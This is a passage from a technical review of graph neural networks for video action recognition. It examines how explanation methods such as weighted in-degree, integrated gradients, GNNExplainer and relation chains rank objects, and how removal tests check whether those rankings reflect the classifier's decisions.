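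Because ViGAT squares the scores, a strongly negative score gets as much weight as a strongly positive one. Suppose the cup's scores with three objects are 3, −3 and 1. The squares are 9, 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. A softmax would have given 0.88, 0.002 and 0.12. A heavy edge therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two objects go together, and could mean the opposite.

The last step averages all 50 nodes equally. An object can affect the result only through its weight in each node's update, including its own. The adjacency matrix holds these weights, which is why it became a source of importance scores.

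Splitting the graph by frame also removes some relations that an explanation might need. A hand in one frame has no edge to a cup in the next, because only the frames themselves are connected. If the action depends on the hand arriving before the cup moves, no single edge in ViGAT can show that order.

### Symbolic graphs

Symbolic graphs leave out appearance and use only words a person can read. One example from driving is the qualitative explainable graph, which Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) combine with a graph network in *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks*. Each road user or object in a scene gets one node, which contains only its type, such as "truck" or "pedestrian". An edge links any two objects that appear together in at least one frame.

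The edges hold most of the information, in six features from three schemes for describing space in words. The first scheme uses fixed thresholds to sort the distance between two boxes into "very close", "close", "far" and "very far". The second describes how the objects move relative to each other, and the third describes how their boxes line up along each axis. A person can therefore read the whole input, but someone chose the thresholds, and a pedestrian just beyond the limit for "close" counts as "far".

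The network turns these words into vectors and passes messages through two attention layers. To judge an object j, it then joins three vectors: one for the car that carries the camera, one for the relation between that car and the object, and one for the object itself:

v = [x_0 ‖ e_0j ‖ x_j]

The symbol ‖ means that the lists are joined end to end. Two further layers turn v into a yes-or-no answer to whether object j is relevant to the driving decision, as judged by human annotators. Because this answer doesn't identify the action taking place, the results provide little direct evidence about action recognition.

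Belmecheri and colleagues showed what context from the rest of the graph can add by comparing their network with a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees that judges each pair of objects without the rest of the scene. Of the objects that the graph network flagged, 17.6% were ones the annotators had marked, compared with 8.8% for the random forest. But the graph network found only 63.2% of the marked objects, while the random forest found 71.9%. The random forest therefore did better on this metric, although the paper describes the gains as covering all of them. Belmecheri and colleagues also concede that the inner workings of the graph layers "remain somewhat opaque", even though every word in the input is readable.

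*Real-Time Manipulation Action Recognition with a Factorized Graph Sequence Encoder* (Erdogan, Aksoy and Sariel, 2025) extends this approach in a system that names actions. The system builds one graph per frame. Each node is a one-hot class label, and each edge is a list of 14 ones and zeros, one for each named relation. Some relations describe position, such as "above" and "inside", and others describe movement, such as "getting close" and "moving together". The system works out the relations from 3D boxes in consecutive frames and drops an edge if the two objects are too far apart.

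Two attention layers pass messages along the edges. The system then keeps only the vectors of the hand nodes, a step called hand pooling. A transformer, a network that relates all the items in a sequence to one another, takes the hand vectors from a window of frames and outputs an action for each frame. The window slides forward, so each frame receives a label from every window that includes it, and the system assigns the most common one. With a window of 75 graphs, up to 75 windows can vote on a frame's label, and the graph weights in one window would explain only that window's vote.

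The whole network has 269,000 parameters and processes about 66 frames per second on an ordinary graphics card. On Bimacs, which has about two and a quarter hours of two-handed tasks such as cooking, it reached a macro-F1 of 80.3. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the actions, so rare actions count as much as common ones.) The best earlier real-time system scored 66.0. A system that processes the whole video at once scored 88.6, with 74 times as many parameters.

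Erdogan and colleagues also tested a video transformer that used only colour images, and it scored 63.5 against 78.3 for the symbolic graphs. This is the best evidence here that a readable graph needn't reduce accuracy, but it comes from one of the six train–test splits and from a dataset with only six people, which gives a large video network little to learn from. The graphs also used data from depth cameras.

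Much of the accuracy comes from the transformer, which is not a graph. With a window of 30 graphs, removing it lowered macro-F1 from 78.1 to 61.2. The named relations in a single frame are easy to read, but the transformer processes the order of events, and it is no more readable than any other network.

### What message passing does to the nodes

In all these designs except the Object Relation Network, message passing changes what a node represents. In the cup clip, the cup's node draws 0.6 of its new vector from the person, 0.3 from the sink and 0.1 from itself. Suppose the person's node draws 0.5 from itself, 0.4 from the cup and 0.1 from the sink, and the sink's node draws 0.6 from itself, 0.3 from the person and 0.1 from the cup.

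After one step, the cup's node is only 10% cup. In the next step it again takes 60% of its value from the person's node, which is now half person and nearly half cup. After this second step, the cup's node is 45% person, 28% cup and 27% sink. A real network also applies learned transformations between the steps, so the shares can't be stated this neatly, but the nodes mix in the same way. A diagram would still label the node "cup", because it takes its labels from the detector.

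How far the mixing spreads depends on the edges. Erdogan and colleagues note that information travels one link per layer, so with two layers a node can receive information from its neighbours' neighbours. If a tap touches the sink and the sink touches the cup, some information about the tap reaches the cup's node. In ViGAT every object links to every other object in the frame, so a single layer can mix all 50 objects. ViGAT also computes its adjacency matrix once, from the original vectors, and reuses it in the second layer. There, the weight from "person" to "cup" applies to a vector that already includes information about other objects.

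Hand pooling depends on this mixing. The hand nodes start with the same label in every frame, and the transformer receives only those nodes, so information about the cup or the knife has to reach them through messages. Hand pooling works better than averaging all the nodes, with a macro-F1 of 78.1 against 75.6. But a read-out that ranked the nodes at that point could list only hands.

Adding more layers makes the nodes harder to read, and often doesn't help accuracy either. With enough layers, all the nodes in a graph start to look alike, a problem known as over-smoothing. Erdogan and colleagues tested an earlier network that joins the graphs of successive frames into one long graph. As the window grew from 10 frames to 30, its macro-F1 fell from 63.0 to 51.0, although it had more information to work with. Giving it more rounds of message passing, so that information could cross the longer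 graph, lowered the score to 42.9. (These figures, too, come from a single split.)

Gkalelis and colleagues tried one to four layers in ViGAT. On MiniKinetics, a set of ten-second clips, accuracy was 81.6% with one layer, 82.2% with two, 81.2% with three and 80.8% with four. On the two other datasets, the scores with one and two layers differed by at most 0.02 points. One layer is a reasonable choice for someone who cares about inspection, despite the loss of 0.6 points on MiniKinetics, because each weight in the matrix then at least applies to a vector that describes one object.

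There are other ways to limit the mixing. The network in *Learning to Evolve Scenes* adds the messages to the node's own vector and doesn't replace it:

x_j(new) = x_j + φ_2(mean of φ_1(x_i ‖ y_ij ‖ x_j))

The mean runs over the neighbours i of node j, y_ij describes the relation on the edge, and φ_1 and φ_2 are small learned networks. The sum still includes the cup's own vector, but nobody can separate it from the messages from the result alone.

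Ou and colleagues keep relations separate from objects for longer. They give each person–object relation its own node, which holds the relative position of the two boxes and the name of the relation, and link it only to the same pair's relation in nearby frames. The node for "person–chair" can therefore change from "sitting on" to "not contacting" without using any information about the pillow. A later module feeds the relations back into the object graph, and the system joins the result to a feature vector for the whole video, so relations and objects are no longer separate when the system predicts the label.

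In Belmecheri and colleagues' network, the vector v is partly readable. Message passing mixes the two object vectors with information from the rest of the scene before the network joins the three parts of v, but the middle part still describes only the relation between the car and the other object.

### Building and pruning graphs of first-person video

Recent systems for first-person video build their graphs from text. In *Learning to Evolve Scenes*, a vision-language model processes five frames per second and outputs short triplets such as "cup_1, on, table_1". A detector then searches the frame for each object, and the system maps the words to its fixed lists of 1,480 object labels and 387 relation labels. Finally, it merges the graphs from successive frames, matching objects by tracking their masks and, if that fails, by appearance. The merged graphs average about 11 nodes and 16 edges.

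Merging helps when a hand briefly hides an object, because the object stays in the graph if any frame shows it. But the matching can fail, as in one published example of a person crocheting, where the merged graph has several nodes for the crochet hook because its box changes so much as she works. So even before message passing, nodes and objects may not match one to one.

Graphs built this way can contain many things unrelated to the action. *Learning to Evolve Scenes* addresses this by prompting the model not to describe objects that aren't part of any interaction. *G3Ego*, published in August 2026, describes a more explicit method that uses the camera wearer's gaze, recorded by an eye tracker.

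The system starts with a full graph for each frame. It has nodes for the camera wearer, the main verb in the caption, any other verbs, and the objects. To prune the graph, it finds the object whose box centre c_i is closest to the gaze point g:

o_gaze = the object i with the smallest distance ‖g − c_i‖

It keeps that object, the camera wearer, the main verb and any objects that the caption links directly to that verb. It deletes everything else. On MECCANO, the motorbike-assembly dataset, this reduces the average graph from 13.57 nodes and 8.13 edges to 3.75 nodes and 2.75 edges. On EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos, the average graph is small to begin with, and pruning only reduces it from 4.51 nodes to 3.77.

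Pruning raised accuracy on MECCANO modestly, from 37.3% to 37.9%, in a version with ten frames per clip, and macro-F1 rose from 8.6 to 10.6. Keeping two objects at random, to test whether smaller graphs were simply easier to learn from, lowered accuracy to 21.2%, so it clearly matters which objects stay. It's less clear how much gaze contributes, because the rule also keeps the main verb's objects, and none of the comparisons keeps those alone. Giving the network the gaze coordinates as an extra input lowered accuracy to 23.5%.

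Other changes helped more, such as adding a list of 20 numbers for the positions of the hands and the objects their boxes overlap. In the full 32-frame system, this raised accuracy from 41.9% to 46.5% and macro-F1 from 15.9 to 21.3. The gain is encouraging for inspection because a person can check these boxes and class numbers. The final macro-F1 was the highest of the methods compared, although the best video model, which also used depth images, had a higher accuracy of 52.8%.

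Surprisingly, the system does best without message passing. It turns the parts of each graph into vectors, joins them into one, and feeds the result to a transformer that works over time. Without hand features, this version reached 41.9%, compared with 33.8% for a graph attention network trained on the same pruned graphs. Message passing may add little because the pruned graphs have so few nodes.

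The graph's small size is also misleading about what the system depends on. Without the whole-frame description in the main-verb node, accuracy dropped to 27.0%, slightly below the 27.3% from always answering with the most common action. The captions come from a 33-billion-parameter model that runs on every frame, while the part the researchers trained has 105 million parameters.

Pruning makes the graph easier to inspect, since four nodes are much easier to check than fourteen. But it adds another possible reason for a missing object. If the bolt isn't in the graph, the caption may have left it out, the detector may have missed it, or the pruning rule may have deleted it. Saving the full graph along with the pruned one would let an inspector tell whether pruning removed the object.

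Pruning also makes the graph look more plausible without making it more faithful to what the classifier computes, because the rule is applied before the classifier runs. The rule keeps whatever the person is looking at and whatever the caption connects with the verb.

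## Reading out which objects and interactions mattered

Pruning shows which objects reached the classifier, but not which of them decided the label. An inspector needs a read-out to learn that. Some read-outs rank types of object over a whole action, and others rank the individual objects or relations in one clip. Several give the same ranking whatever label the network outputs, which readers can easily miss when a figure prints the ranking next to the label.

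### One diagram for each action

In the Object Relation Network, each term h(o_j, o_k) belongs to one pair of objects until the network adds the terms together. Baradel and colleagues used these terms to draw diagrams for four VLOG labels, including a hand touching a bed. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on all the clips with the label, and keep the output of h for every pair of objects.
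2. Add up the numbers in each output, so that each pair has a single activation.
3. Look up the detector's class labels for the two objects, and add the activation to the total for that combination, such as person–bed.
4. Divide each total by how often the two classes appear together.
5. Drop the totals below a threshold and draw the rest as lines between object classes, with thicker lines for larger totals.

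Dividing by the number of pairs keeps common objects from dominating. Suppose person–chair pairs occur 1,000 times with a total activation of 1,500, and person–bed pairs occur 200 times with a total of 600. The chair has the larger total, but the bed has twice the activation per pair (3 versus 1.5).

The published diagrams look sensible. For example, handling a bowl gives a strong link between "bowl" and "dining table". Baradel and colleagues describe the links as correlations with the activity, which is accurate because the procedure uses the activity label only to choose the clips. It ignores the later layers, where a large activation might have little effect on the label's score or even lower it.

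A thick person–bed line also doesn't show that the network used the interaction, because h might respond to beds alone. Every pair with a bed would then be active, so it would help to check whether the chair–bed line is just as thick. The diagrams are better suited to finding a misleading cue that the network relies on across a whole class. For example, if the strongest link for touching a cup were between a refrigerator and an oven, the network would probably be recognising kitchens.

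### Weighted in-degree

*ObjectGraphs* (Gkalelis, Goulas and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known score for reading out what mattered in a single video. Its system builds a graph of 50 objects for each of nine frames and passes the results to a recurrent network. ViGAT, a later system from the same group, uses the same score.

Both systems compute the adjacency matrix by squaring the attention scores and dividing each row by its total. The row for the person then gives the share of each object in the person's new vector. The column for the cup gives the cup's share in every object's new vector, including its own. The weighted in-degree (WiD) of an object l is the sum of its column:

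ω_l = Σ_k a_kl

The score is based on the idea that multiplying by the matrix amplifies some objects and weakens others, so the amplified ones should have contributed most to the decision.

For example, a frame might contain a person, a cup and a tree, with attention scores, in that order, of (1, 2, 1) in the person's row, (2, 1, 0) in the cup's row and (1, 2, 1) in the tree's row. Squaring the scores in the person's row gives 1, 4 and 1, which add up to 6. Dividing each by 6 gives weights of 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. The other rows work the same way.

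| Node being updated | Weight on person | Weight on cup | Weight on tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Cup | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Weighted in-degree (column sum before rounding) | 1.13 | 1.53 | 0.33 |

The cup ranks first, followed by the person and the tree. Every row adds up to 1, so the in-degrees in a frame add up to the number of objects and their average is 1. The cup's in-degree of 1.53 means it received about half more weight than the average object in this frame. In-degrees from different frames can't be compared to measure importance to the video, because the average is 1 both in a frame of overlay text and in a frame that shows the action.

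ObjectGraphs averages the in-degrees of all the objects with the same class label, over a frame or the whole video, and ranks the labels rather than the individual objects. This can hide the object that matters. If two people have in-degrees of 2.5 and 0.1, "person" gets 1.3 and ranks below a single lamp with 1.4. Duplicate labels in the detector's vocabulary also cause problems. In a woodworking video that the system mistook for someone attempting a board trick, the top two labels were "skate park" and "skatepark", which the detector treats as different classes. Both referred to the roof of a wooden structure that does look like a skate park, so the read-out suggests a believable reason for the mistake.

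ViGAT ranks both objects and frames. It has one graph of frames in its object path and another in its bypass branch, so each frame has two in-degrees, which Gkalelis and colleagues average. An inspector then looks at the top-ranked objects in the frame with the highest average. The system labelled one video of someone preparing a salad "making lemonade", and its two top-ranked frames show hands cutting lemons. But half of each frame's score comes from the bypass branch, so a frame can rank high for reasons unrelated to the detected objects.

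The published object rankings usually look better than a ranking by detector confidence. In a frame of a wedding, labels such as "couple", "men" and "woman" had the highest in-degrees, while the most confident detections mostly had little to do with the event. For a skiing video, the ranking included a "skier" that was not among the eight most confident detections. Some entries are odd, such as "dog" in a haircut video, and "tree" in both the skiing video and one of someone cleaning windows. Gkalelis and colleagues mark the trees in red as completely irrelevant to the event. They may be irrelevant to a person, but the network could have used them as a sign that the scene was outdoors, and the in-degree doesn't show whether it did.

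### What the in-degree leaves out

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a network much simpler than ViGAT, with one linear layer of message passing, an average over the nodes and a linear layer for the class scores. Let m_lc be the match between object l and class c, meaning the score that the object's own features would give that class after the learned transformations. With K objects, the score for the class is

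score_c = (1/K) Σ_l ω_l m_lc

Each object therefore contributes its in-degree times its match, divided by the number of objects. The in-degree is only one of the two factors.

Suppose the label is "gardening", and the matches are 0.3 for the person, 0 for the cup and 3 for the tree. The person contributes 1.13 × 0.3 / 3, or about 0.11. The cup contributes nothing, and the tree contributes 0.33 × 3 / 3, or about 0.33. Three quarters of the score comes from the object that the in-degree ranks last, and none comes from the object it ranks first. (The numbers are invented to illustrate the point, not measured on a trained network.)

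The in-degree is also the same for every class. Suppose the matches with "drinking" are 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The contributions are then about 0.11, 0.10 and 0, and "gardening" wins by 0.45 to 0.22. The cup contributed almost half of the score for "drinking" and nothing to the score for "gardening", so it counted against the decision, but a figure based on in-degree would still show it as the main reason for "gardening".

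The in-degree also loses the sign of each attention score. If the person's score for the cup were −2, every number in the table would stay the same. The network uses the squared weights, so the in-degree correctly measures how much of the cup's vector the nodes received. But a high value doesn't show that the cup supported the label.

ViGAT and ObjectGraphs both pass messages twice. If both layers were linear, the network would apply the matrix A twice, so the right weights would be the column sums of A multiplied by itself. In the example, these are 1.47 for the person, 1.28 for the cup and 0.24 for the tree. The person now ranks above the cup, even before the matches are included. The real systems also rescale the numbers and set negative ones to zero after each layer, so no column sum gives the exact contributions.

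It's hard to say how often any of this changes the ranking. Training might give the most weight to the objects with the best matches, in which case the in-degree would do well. But an experiment with ObjectGraphs suggests some caution about how much the adjacency matrix matters, because most of the system's accuracy didn't depend on the weights that the in-degree adds up. Replacing the graph with an ordinary layer that has no adjacency matrix lowered mean average precision on a set of internet videos only from 84.2% to 82.9%. Without any objects, it was 80.6%.

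The same doubt applies to attention weights in general. According to *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025), researchers at first warned that attention alone may be an insufficient or misleading explanation, and later argued that it can be informative if validated. One recommended check is whether attention and performance change together.

Some networks have several attention weights per edge. Belmecheri and colleagues suggest, as future work, extracting explanations from the attention weights of their driving network. That network has two attention layers with four sets of weights each, so anyone doing this would have to decide how to combine eight weights per edge.

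### Gradients

Gradient methods work back from the score of one class to the input. The gradient of the "gardening" score with respect to a number in the tree's vector is how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly. Gradients can mislead when a score has levelled off. If a clear view of the tree already pushes the score to its maximum, a slight change in the vector barely changes it, so the gradient is near zero even though the label depended on the tree.

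Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which compares methods of this kind, describes the path as a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The credit for input number i is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average of ∂score_c/∂x_i along the line from b to x)

Here x is the actual input and b is the baseline, often a list of zeros. In practice, a program computes the gradient at several dozen points along the line and averages the results. An inspector can add up the credits for all the numbers in an object's vector to get one figure for the object, which may be negative. The credits for the whole input add up to the difference between its score and the baseline's score.

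In the person–cup–tree example, with the adjacency matrix held fixed and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives exactly the contributions calculated above (0.11, 0 and 0.33). These contributions reflect both the in-degree and the match, and they are specific to a class. In a real attention network, the matrix also depends on the input, so the weights would change along the path from the baseline to the input. The cup's contribution would then include its effect on how much weight the other objects received.

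Class activation mapping, which needs less computation, multiplies each node's final vector by the class weights. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* describes the graph version as a simple adaptation of a method for image networks. In the example, class activation mapping gives the person and the tree 0.18 each and the cup 0.08. The person scores as high as the tree because, after message passing, the person's node contains as much information from the tree as the tree's own node does. The scores are correct for the nodes, but a reader would take them as scores for the objects.

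*Rashomon in the Streets* uses integrated gradients on a graph network for driving. The network classifies the car's action as one of 12 combinations of direction and speed, such as steering left while driving slowly. The procedure then picks the road user or object with the highest attribution as the cause of the action.

The attribution is for the action that really took place, even if the network predicted a different one. That makes sense for finding the cause of an event, which is the paper's aim. For inspecting the network it would be a mistake. If the car stopped and the network predicted "going straight", the read-out would list the evidence for stopping, and the inspector would learn little about why the prediction was wrong. Someone debugging a classifier should attribute the predicted label, and perhaps the true one as well for comparison. (The paper also found that retrained copies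 of the network often ranked the features differently.)

Graphs are an awkward fit for integrated gradients because there may be no intermediate values between the baseline and the input. An edge is present or absent, and a relation is "close" or "far". Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, argue that the method assumes continuous data and is therefore ill-suited to graphs. They propose an extension that picked out the decisive structures in four synthetic datasets and highlighted important features better than the ordinary version in three real ones. Those tests involved classifying nodes, not videos. The objection is weaker for a system like ViGAT than for symbolic graphs, because ViGAT's appearance vectors and edge weights are both continuous.

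The baseline is a problem even with continuous features, because setting an object's features to zero doesn't remove the object. It still has a row in the matrix and is still counted in the average. The credit for the cup is therefore relative to a blank object in the cup's position rather than to a frame without a cup.

### Learned masks

Another approach is to remove parts of the graph and see whether the label survives. Trying every combination is impossible, because a frame with three objects has nine weights and 512 possible sets of edges, and a frame with 50 objects has 2,500 weights. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, replaced the search with an optimisation. The network stays as it is, and the procedure learns a mask over its edges:

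1. Give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each edge weight by its mask value and run the network on the result.
3. Adjust the mask values by gradient descent to make the chosen label as probable as possible, with a penalty for keeping too much of the graph and another for values that aren't close to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mask settles, then drop the edges with low values.

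The part to be minimised, apart from the penalties, is

−log P(y = c | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

where A is the adjacency matrix, X holds the node features, M is the table of numbers being learned, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The edges that remain are the explanation. For the cup clip, they might be person–cup and cup–sink.

The procedure can also learn a mask over features, which selects the positions in the node vectors that matter. It replaces the values at the other positions with values drawn from other nodes, so the network receives realistic numbers that carry no information about this object. It does this rather than set them to zero because a value near zero can itself be informative. The selected features can be readable in symbolic graphs, but a person can't interpret individual positions in an appearance vector.

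The inspector chooses which label to explain. Running the procedure once for "put cup in sink" and once for "take cup out of sink" gives two masks to compare, which an in-degree can't provide. Ying and colleagues make a related criticism of attention weights. In a network that labels every node, the weights are the same for all predictions, even though an edge may be essential for one node's label and useless for another's.

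A mask can also capture edges that matter only in combination. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that is important only if another path completes a loop. Adding up separate edge scores would miss this, but the mask works on all the edges at once.

The GNNExplainer paper tested the method mainly on artificial graphs with planted patterns, such as five-node "houses" attached to a random network, where the pattern determines the label. GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate at finding the planted edges than the alternatives, which included gradients and attention weights. The paper also tested it on real molecules, where it picked out chemical groups known to cause mutations, but not on graphs made from video.

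The closest application to action recognition is in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026), which shows the edges that GNNExplainer and several newer methods select for climbing, sit-ups and running. The graph's nodes are body joints, not detected objects, and a viewer can judge only whether the highlighted limbs look right.

Ying and colleagues concede that the mathematical assumption behind optimising a learned mask doesn't hold for neural networks, though they report that the optimisation usually reaches a good solution. A different starting point might still produce a different mask. Masks can also leave edges half removed, which the network may never have received in training and which can produce strange outputs. In ViGAT, for example, multiplying the normalised weights by a mask means that the rows no longer add up to 1.

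Learning a mask takes more computation than the other methods, because every video needs its own optimisation. The mask is as large as the adjacency matrix, so explaining one ActivityNet video in ViGAT would mean learning roughly 329,000 values, including those for the bypass branch's graph of frames. Gkalelis and colleagues prefer the in-degree partly because it avoids this extra training. They also object that masks fitted to one graph at a time may miss what the network does in general, though that seems less serious if the aim is to explain one decision.

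### Chains of spatial relations

The read-outs so far list objects or pairs of objects, but don't describe what happened between them. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Action Recognition by Salient Qualitative Spatial Object Relation Chains*, built a classifier whose inputs are chains, each giving two types of object and the successive spatial relations between them. The chain "hand, box, disconnected, partially overlapping" means that the bounding boxes of a hand and a box were apart and then overlapped, as one would expect when someone picks up a box.

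Single chains can be misleading. A car's outline may start to overlap a parking space because the car is parking or because it is passing by. If another chain shows the car going from overlapping the space to being inside it, parking is much more likely. Hua and colleagues therefore make the score of each chain depend on the others in the clip:

1. Divide the video into clips, and work out the relations between the objects' boxes in every frame.
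2. List the chains in each clip as a vector x, with a 1 for each chain that occurs and a 0 for each that doesn't.
3. Multiply x by a learned matrix M, so that the raw score of chain i is s_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j.
4. Apply a softmax to turn the raw scores into positive saliency scores that add up to 1.
5. Multiply each entry of x by its saliency score, and pass the result through ordinary layers that output the action.
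6. Report the chains with the highest saliency scores among those that occurred.

This kind of explanation is much easier to check than a list of objects. For a video of someone cleaning a microwave, the top chain had the cloth overlapping the microwave and then ending up inside it, which anyone can look for in the video. But the chains name only types of object, not individual objects, and the matrix M grows quickly. With 12 types of object, four relations and a single change per chain, there are 1,728 possible chains, and M has about three million entries.

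Hua and colleagues write the saliency score as if it depended on the predicted action, but the action doesn't appear in steps 3 and 4, so the ranking is the same whichever label is predicted. The layers in step 5 can also give a low-ranked chain a large weight and a high-ranked chain almost none. This is another form of the tree problem, because the scores measure how strongly each chain was passed on, not how it affected the label.

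They tested the system on two sets of household videos of four people performing actions. CAD120 has 124 long videos, and CAD120++ is the same footage relabelled by Zhuo and colleagues as 551 short videos of simple actions, such as picking and placing. The rule-based systems used for comparison score a chain by how often it occurs in videos of an action, minus a multiple of how often it occurs in other videos. They then use either all the chains above a threshold or only the best one.

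| System | CAD120 accuracy (%) | CAD120++ accuracy (%) | Accepted explanation ranked first (%) | In top two (%) | In top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 67.3 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| Best-chain rule | 71.0 | 54.3 | 29.8 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| Hua and colleagues | 95.9 | 69.5 | 61.6 | 73.8 | 84.1 |

The accuracy gains are large, though the rules are weak baselines and the datasets are small. The last three columns, for CAD120++, need more careful interpretation because they compare the read-out with explanations that people wrote in advance for each action, such as a hand going from not holding a box to holding it. Hua and colleagues translated these explanations into chains. The scores therefore measure plausibility, meaning how often the read-out agrees with people.

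The test also looks up the accepted explanations for the predicted action, not the true one. If the system mistakes "place" for "pick" and lists a typical chain for "pick", the explanation counts as a success. Only seven of the ten actions have accepted chains. Opening and closing are missing because they depend on an object's state, such as whether a microwave door is open, and the chains can't express state.

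Hua and colleagues also found that accuracy and the share of accepted explanations rose together during training. They take this as evidence that good saliency scores help recognition. They may be right, but most things that a network learns improve over training, and a comparison with a version without the saliency step would have been a better test.

Their most doubtful proposal is to use the system to explain other classifiers. They say that if a more accurate black-box network gives the same label, the chains describe that network's reasoning. But two models can agree on "clean" when one has used the movement of the cloth and the other the look of the kitchen. The chains would then describe the video reasonably well without explaining how the other network chose its label.

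### The read-outs side by side

| Read-out | What it ranks | Specific to a class? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Relation Network diagrams | Pairs of object types over many clips | Only through the choice of clips | One run over every clip of the action |
| In-degree in ObjectGraphs | Object types in a frame or video | No | A few additions after the normal run |
| In-degree in ViGAT | Individual objects, and frames | No | A few additions after the normal run |
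| Class activation mapping | Nodes after message passing | Yes | One multiplication per node |
| Integrated gradients | Individual objects or single features | Yes | Dozens of gradient calculations per clip |
| GNNExplainer | Edges between individual objects, and features | Yes | A new optimisation for each clip and label |
| Relation chains of Hua and colleagues | Changes in the relation between two object types | No | Almost nothing per clip, but the classifier must use chains as its input |

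## Testing whether the read-out reflects the decision

If a read-out ranks the cup above the tree, removing the cup should change the action score more than removing the tree. Removal tests check this by running the classifier on the whole input and again on part of it. Keeping only the top-ranked part shows whether it is enough for the label (sufficiency), and removing only that part shows whether the label depended on it (necessity).

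### Four scores

Gkalelis and colleagues tested ViGAT with four scores. Two of them follow the label that the network predicted from the full video. Let y be the network's score for that label, and y_top its score for the same label when it receives only the top-ranked part:

average drop = mean of max(0, y − y_top) / y

increase in confidence = share of videos with y_top > y

Suppose that keeping only the top-ranked part lowers one video's score from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises another's from 0.50 to 0.70. The first video loses a quarter of its score and the second counts as a drop of zero, so the average drop is 12.5%. One of the two scores rose, so the increase in confidence is 50%. A good explanation has a low average drop and a high increase in confidence. Neither measure accounts for how much a score rises, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.501 would have given the same two results.

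The other two scores, fidelity minus (F−) and fidelity plus (F+), compare accuracy:

F− = accuracy on full videos − accuracy with only the top-ranked part

F+ = accuracy on full videos − accuracy without the top-ranked part

If accuracy is 90% on full videos, 80% with only the top-ranked part and 60% without it, F− is 10 points and F+ is 30. A low F− means the part was nearly sufficient, and a high F+ means it was often necessary. The names aren't standard. Vasu and colleagues also report an F−, but higher is better for theirs.

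F− and F+ test explanations of mistakes poorly because they count only correct answers. Suppose the network labels a salad video "making lemonade", and removing the lemons changes the label to "making tea". Both labels are wrong, so the video adds nothing to F+, even though the lemons mattered. For inspection, it is better to count how often the predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. It is also risky to rely on a single score. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

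### ViGAT's test

Gkalelis and colleagues ran their test on ActivityNet, with 120 frames per video. They ranked the frames by in-degree and kept the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20. They compared this with two other ways of choosing frames: at random, averaged over five draws, and by GCN-Grad-CAM, a method related to class activation mapping that computes its weights from gradients.

The in-degree did better than GCN-Grad-CAM and random choice on all four scores. With one frame kept, it beat GCN-Grad-CAM by about 25 points on the average-drop score, 9 on increase in confidence and 18 on F−. GCN-Grad-CAM was close to random choice on these three scores but much better on F+. In-degrees from the object path worked better than those from the bypass branch, and averaging the two added about 2 points to the increase in confidence.

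This is good evidence that the in-degree finds useful frames. But ActivityNet videos can include interviews, title graphics and black frames with text, and any method that avoids those frames will do better than random choice. A harder comparison would be to run the classifier on each frame separately and keep the highest-scoring frame.

Keeping one frame also removes everything the graph computes between frames. A lone node gets a weight of 1 whatever its attention score, so the network's output is the same as for a video that repeats that frame 120 times. The test therefore shows that the frame supports the label by itself, but not what it contributed alongside the other 119.

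The test's biggest limitation is that it covered frames, not objects. Dropping a frame removes all 50 of its objects and the scene information the bypass branch gets from it, so we can't tell from the results whether the person in a frame mattered more than the tree. Gkalelis and colleagues support the object rankings only with examples from one misclassified video and five others. The doubts about using in-degree to score objects therefore remain.

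### Removal tests closer to objects

No later study seems to have removed the objects or interactions that a graph read-out ranks highest and measured the effect on the action label. Boix-Aldeguer and colleagues came close in an experiment on MECCANO, where they removed groups of objects and measured accuracy. However, they used human annotations to choose the objects, so they didn't test a ranking. Their experiment does suggest that a faithful read-out would often have to rank idle objects high, because those objects lowered the classifier's accuracy, even though such a ranking would look wrong to a person.

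*TraCE* (2026) reports a controlled removal test for a video classifier that explains its labels through learned patterns of movement, called trajectory concepts. Removing the five top-ranked concepts changed 48.7% of predictions on a version of Something-Something that depends on the direction of movement, and removing ten changed 70.1%. Removing five changed 15.9% on UCF-101, where the scene or an object often reveals the action, and only 7.0% on a set of two-person interactions. *TraCE* attributes the 7.0% result to several concepts carrying the same evidence. Removing random concepts changed at most 5.4% of predictions on any dataset, so 48.7% is a large effect and 7.0% is a weak one.

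### When the altered input is the problem

Removal tests are interpreted on the assumption that the score changes because evidence is missing. But ViGAT is trained on frames with 50 objects each, so a frame with three objects is unlike anything in its training data. The score may drop because the input is unfamiliar, even if the removed objects were irrelevant. Such out-of-distribution inputs are the main difficulty with removal tests.

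"Removing" part of a graph is also ambiguous. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing it. Deleting an edge takes it out of the graph, and the network then recomputes the other weights. Silencing an edge sets its message to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

In the cup clip, the cup's weights were 0.6 for the person, 0.3 for the sink and 0.1 for itself. Deleting or silencing the edge from the person changes more than the person's contribution. Deleting it raises the remaining weights to 0.75 for the sink and 0.25 for the cup, so the sink counts two and a half times as much as before. Silencing it leaves the weights at 0.3 and 0.1, so the cup's node receives only 40% of its usual input.

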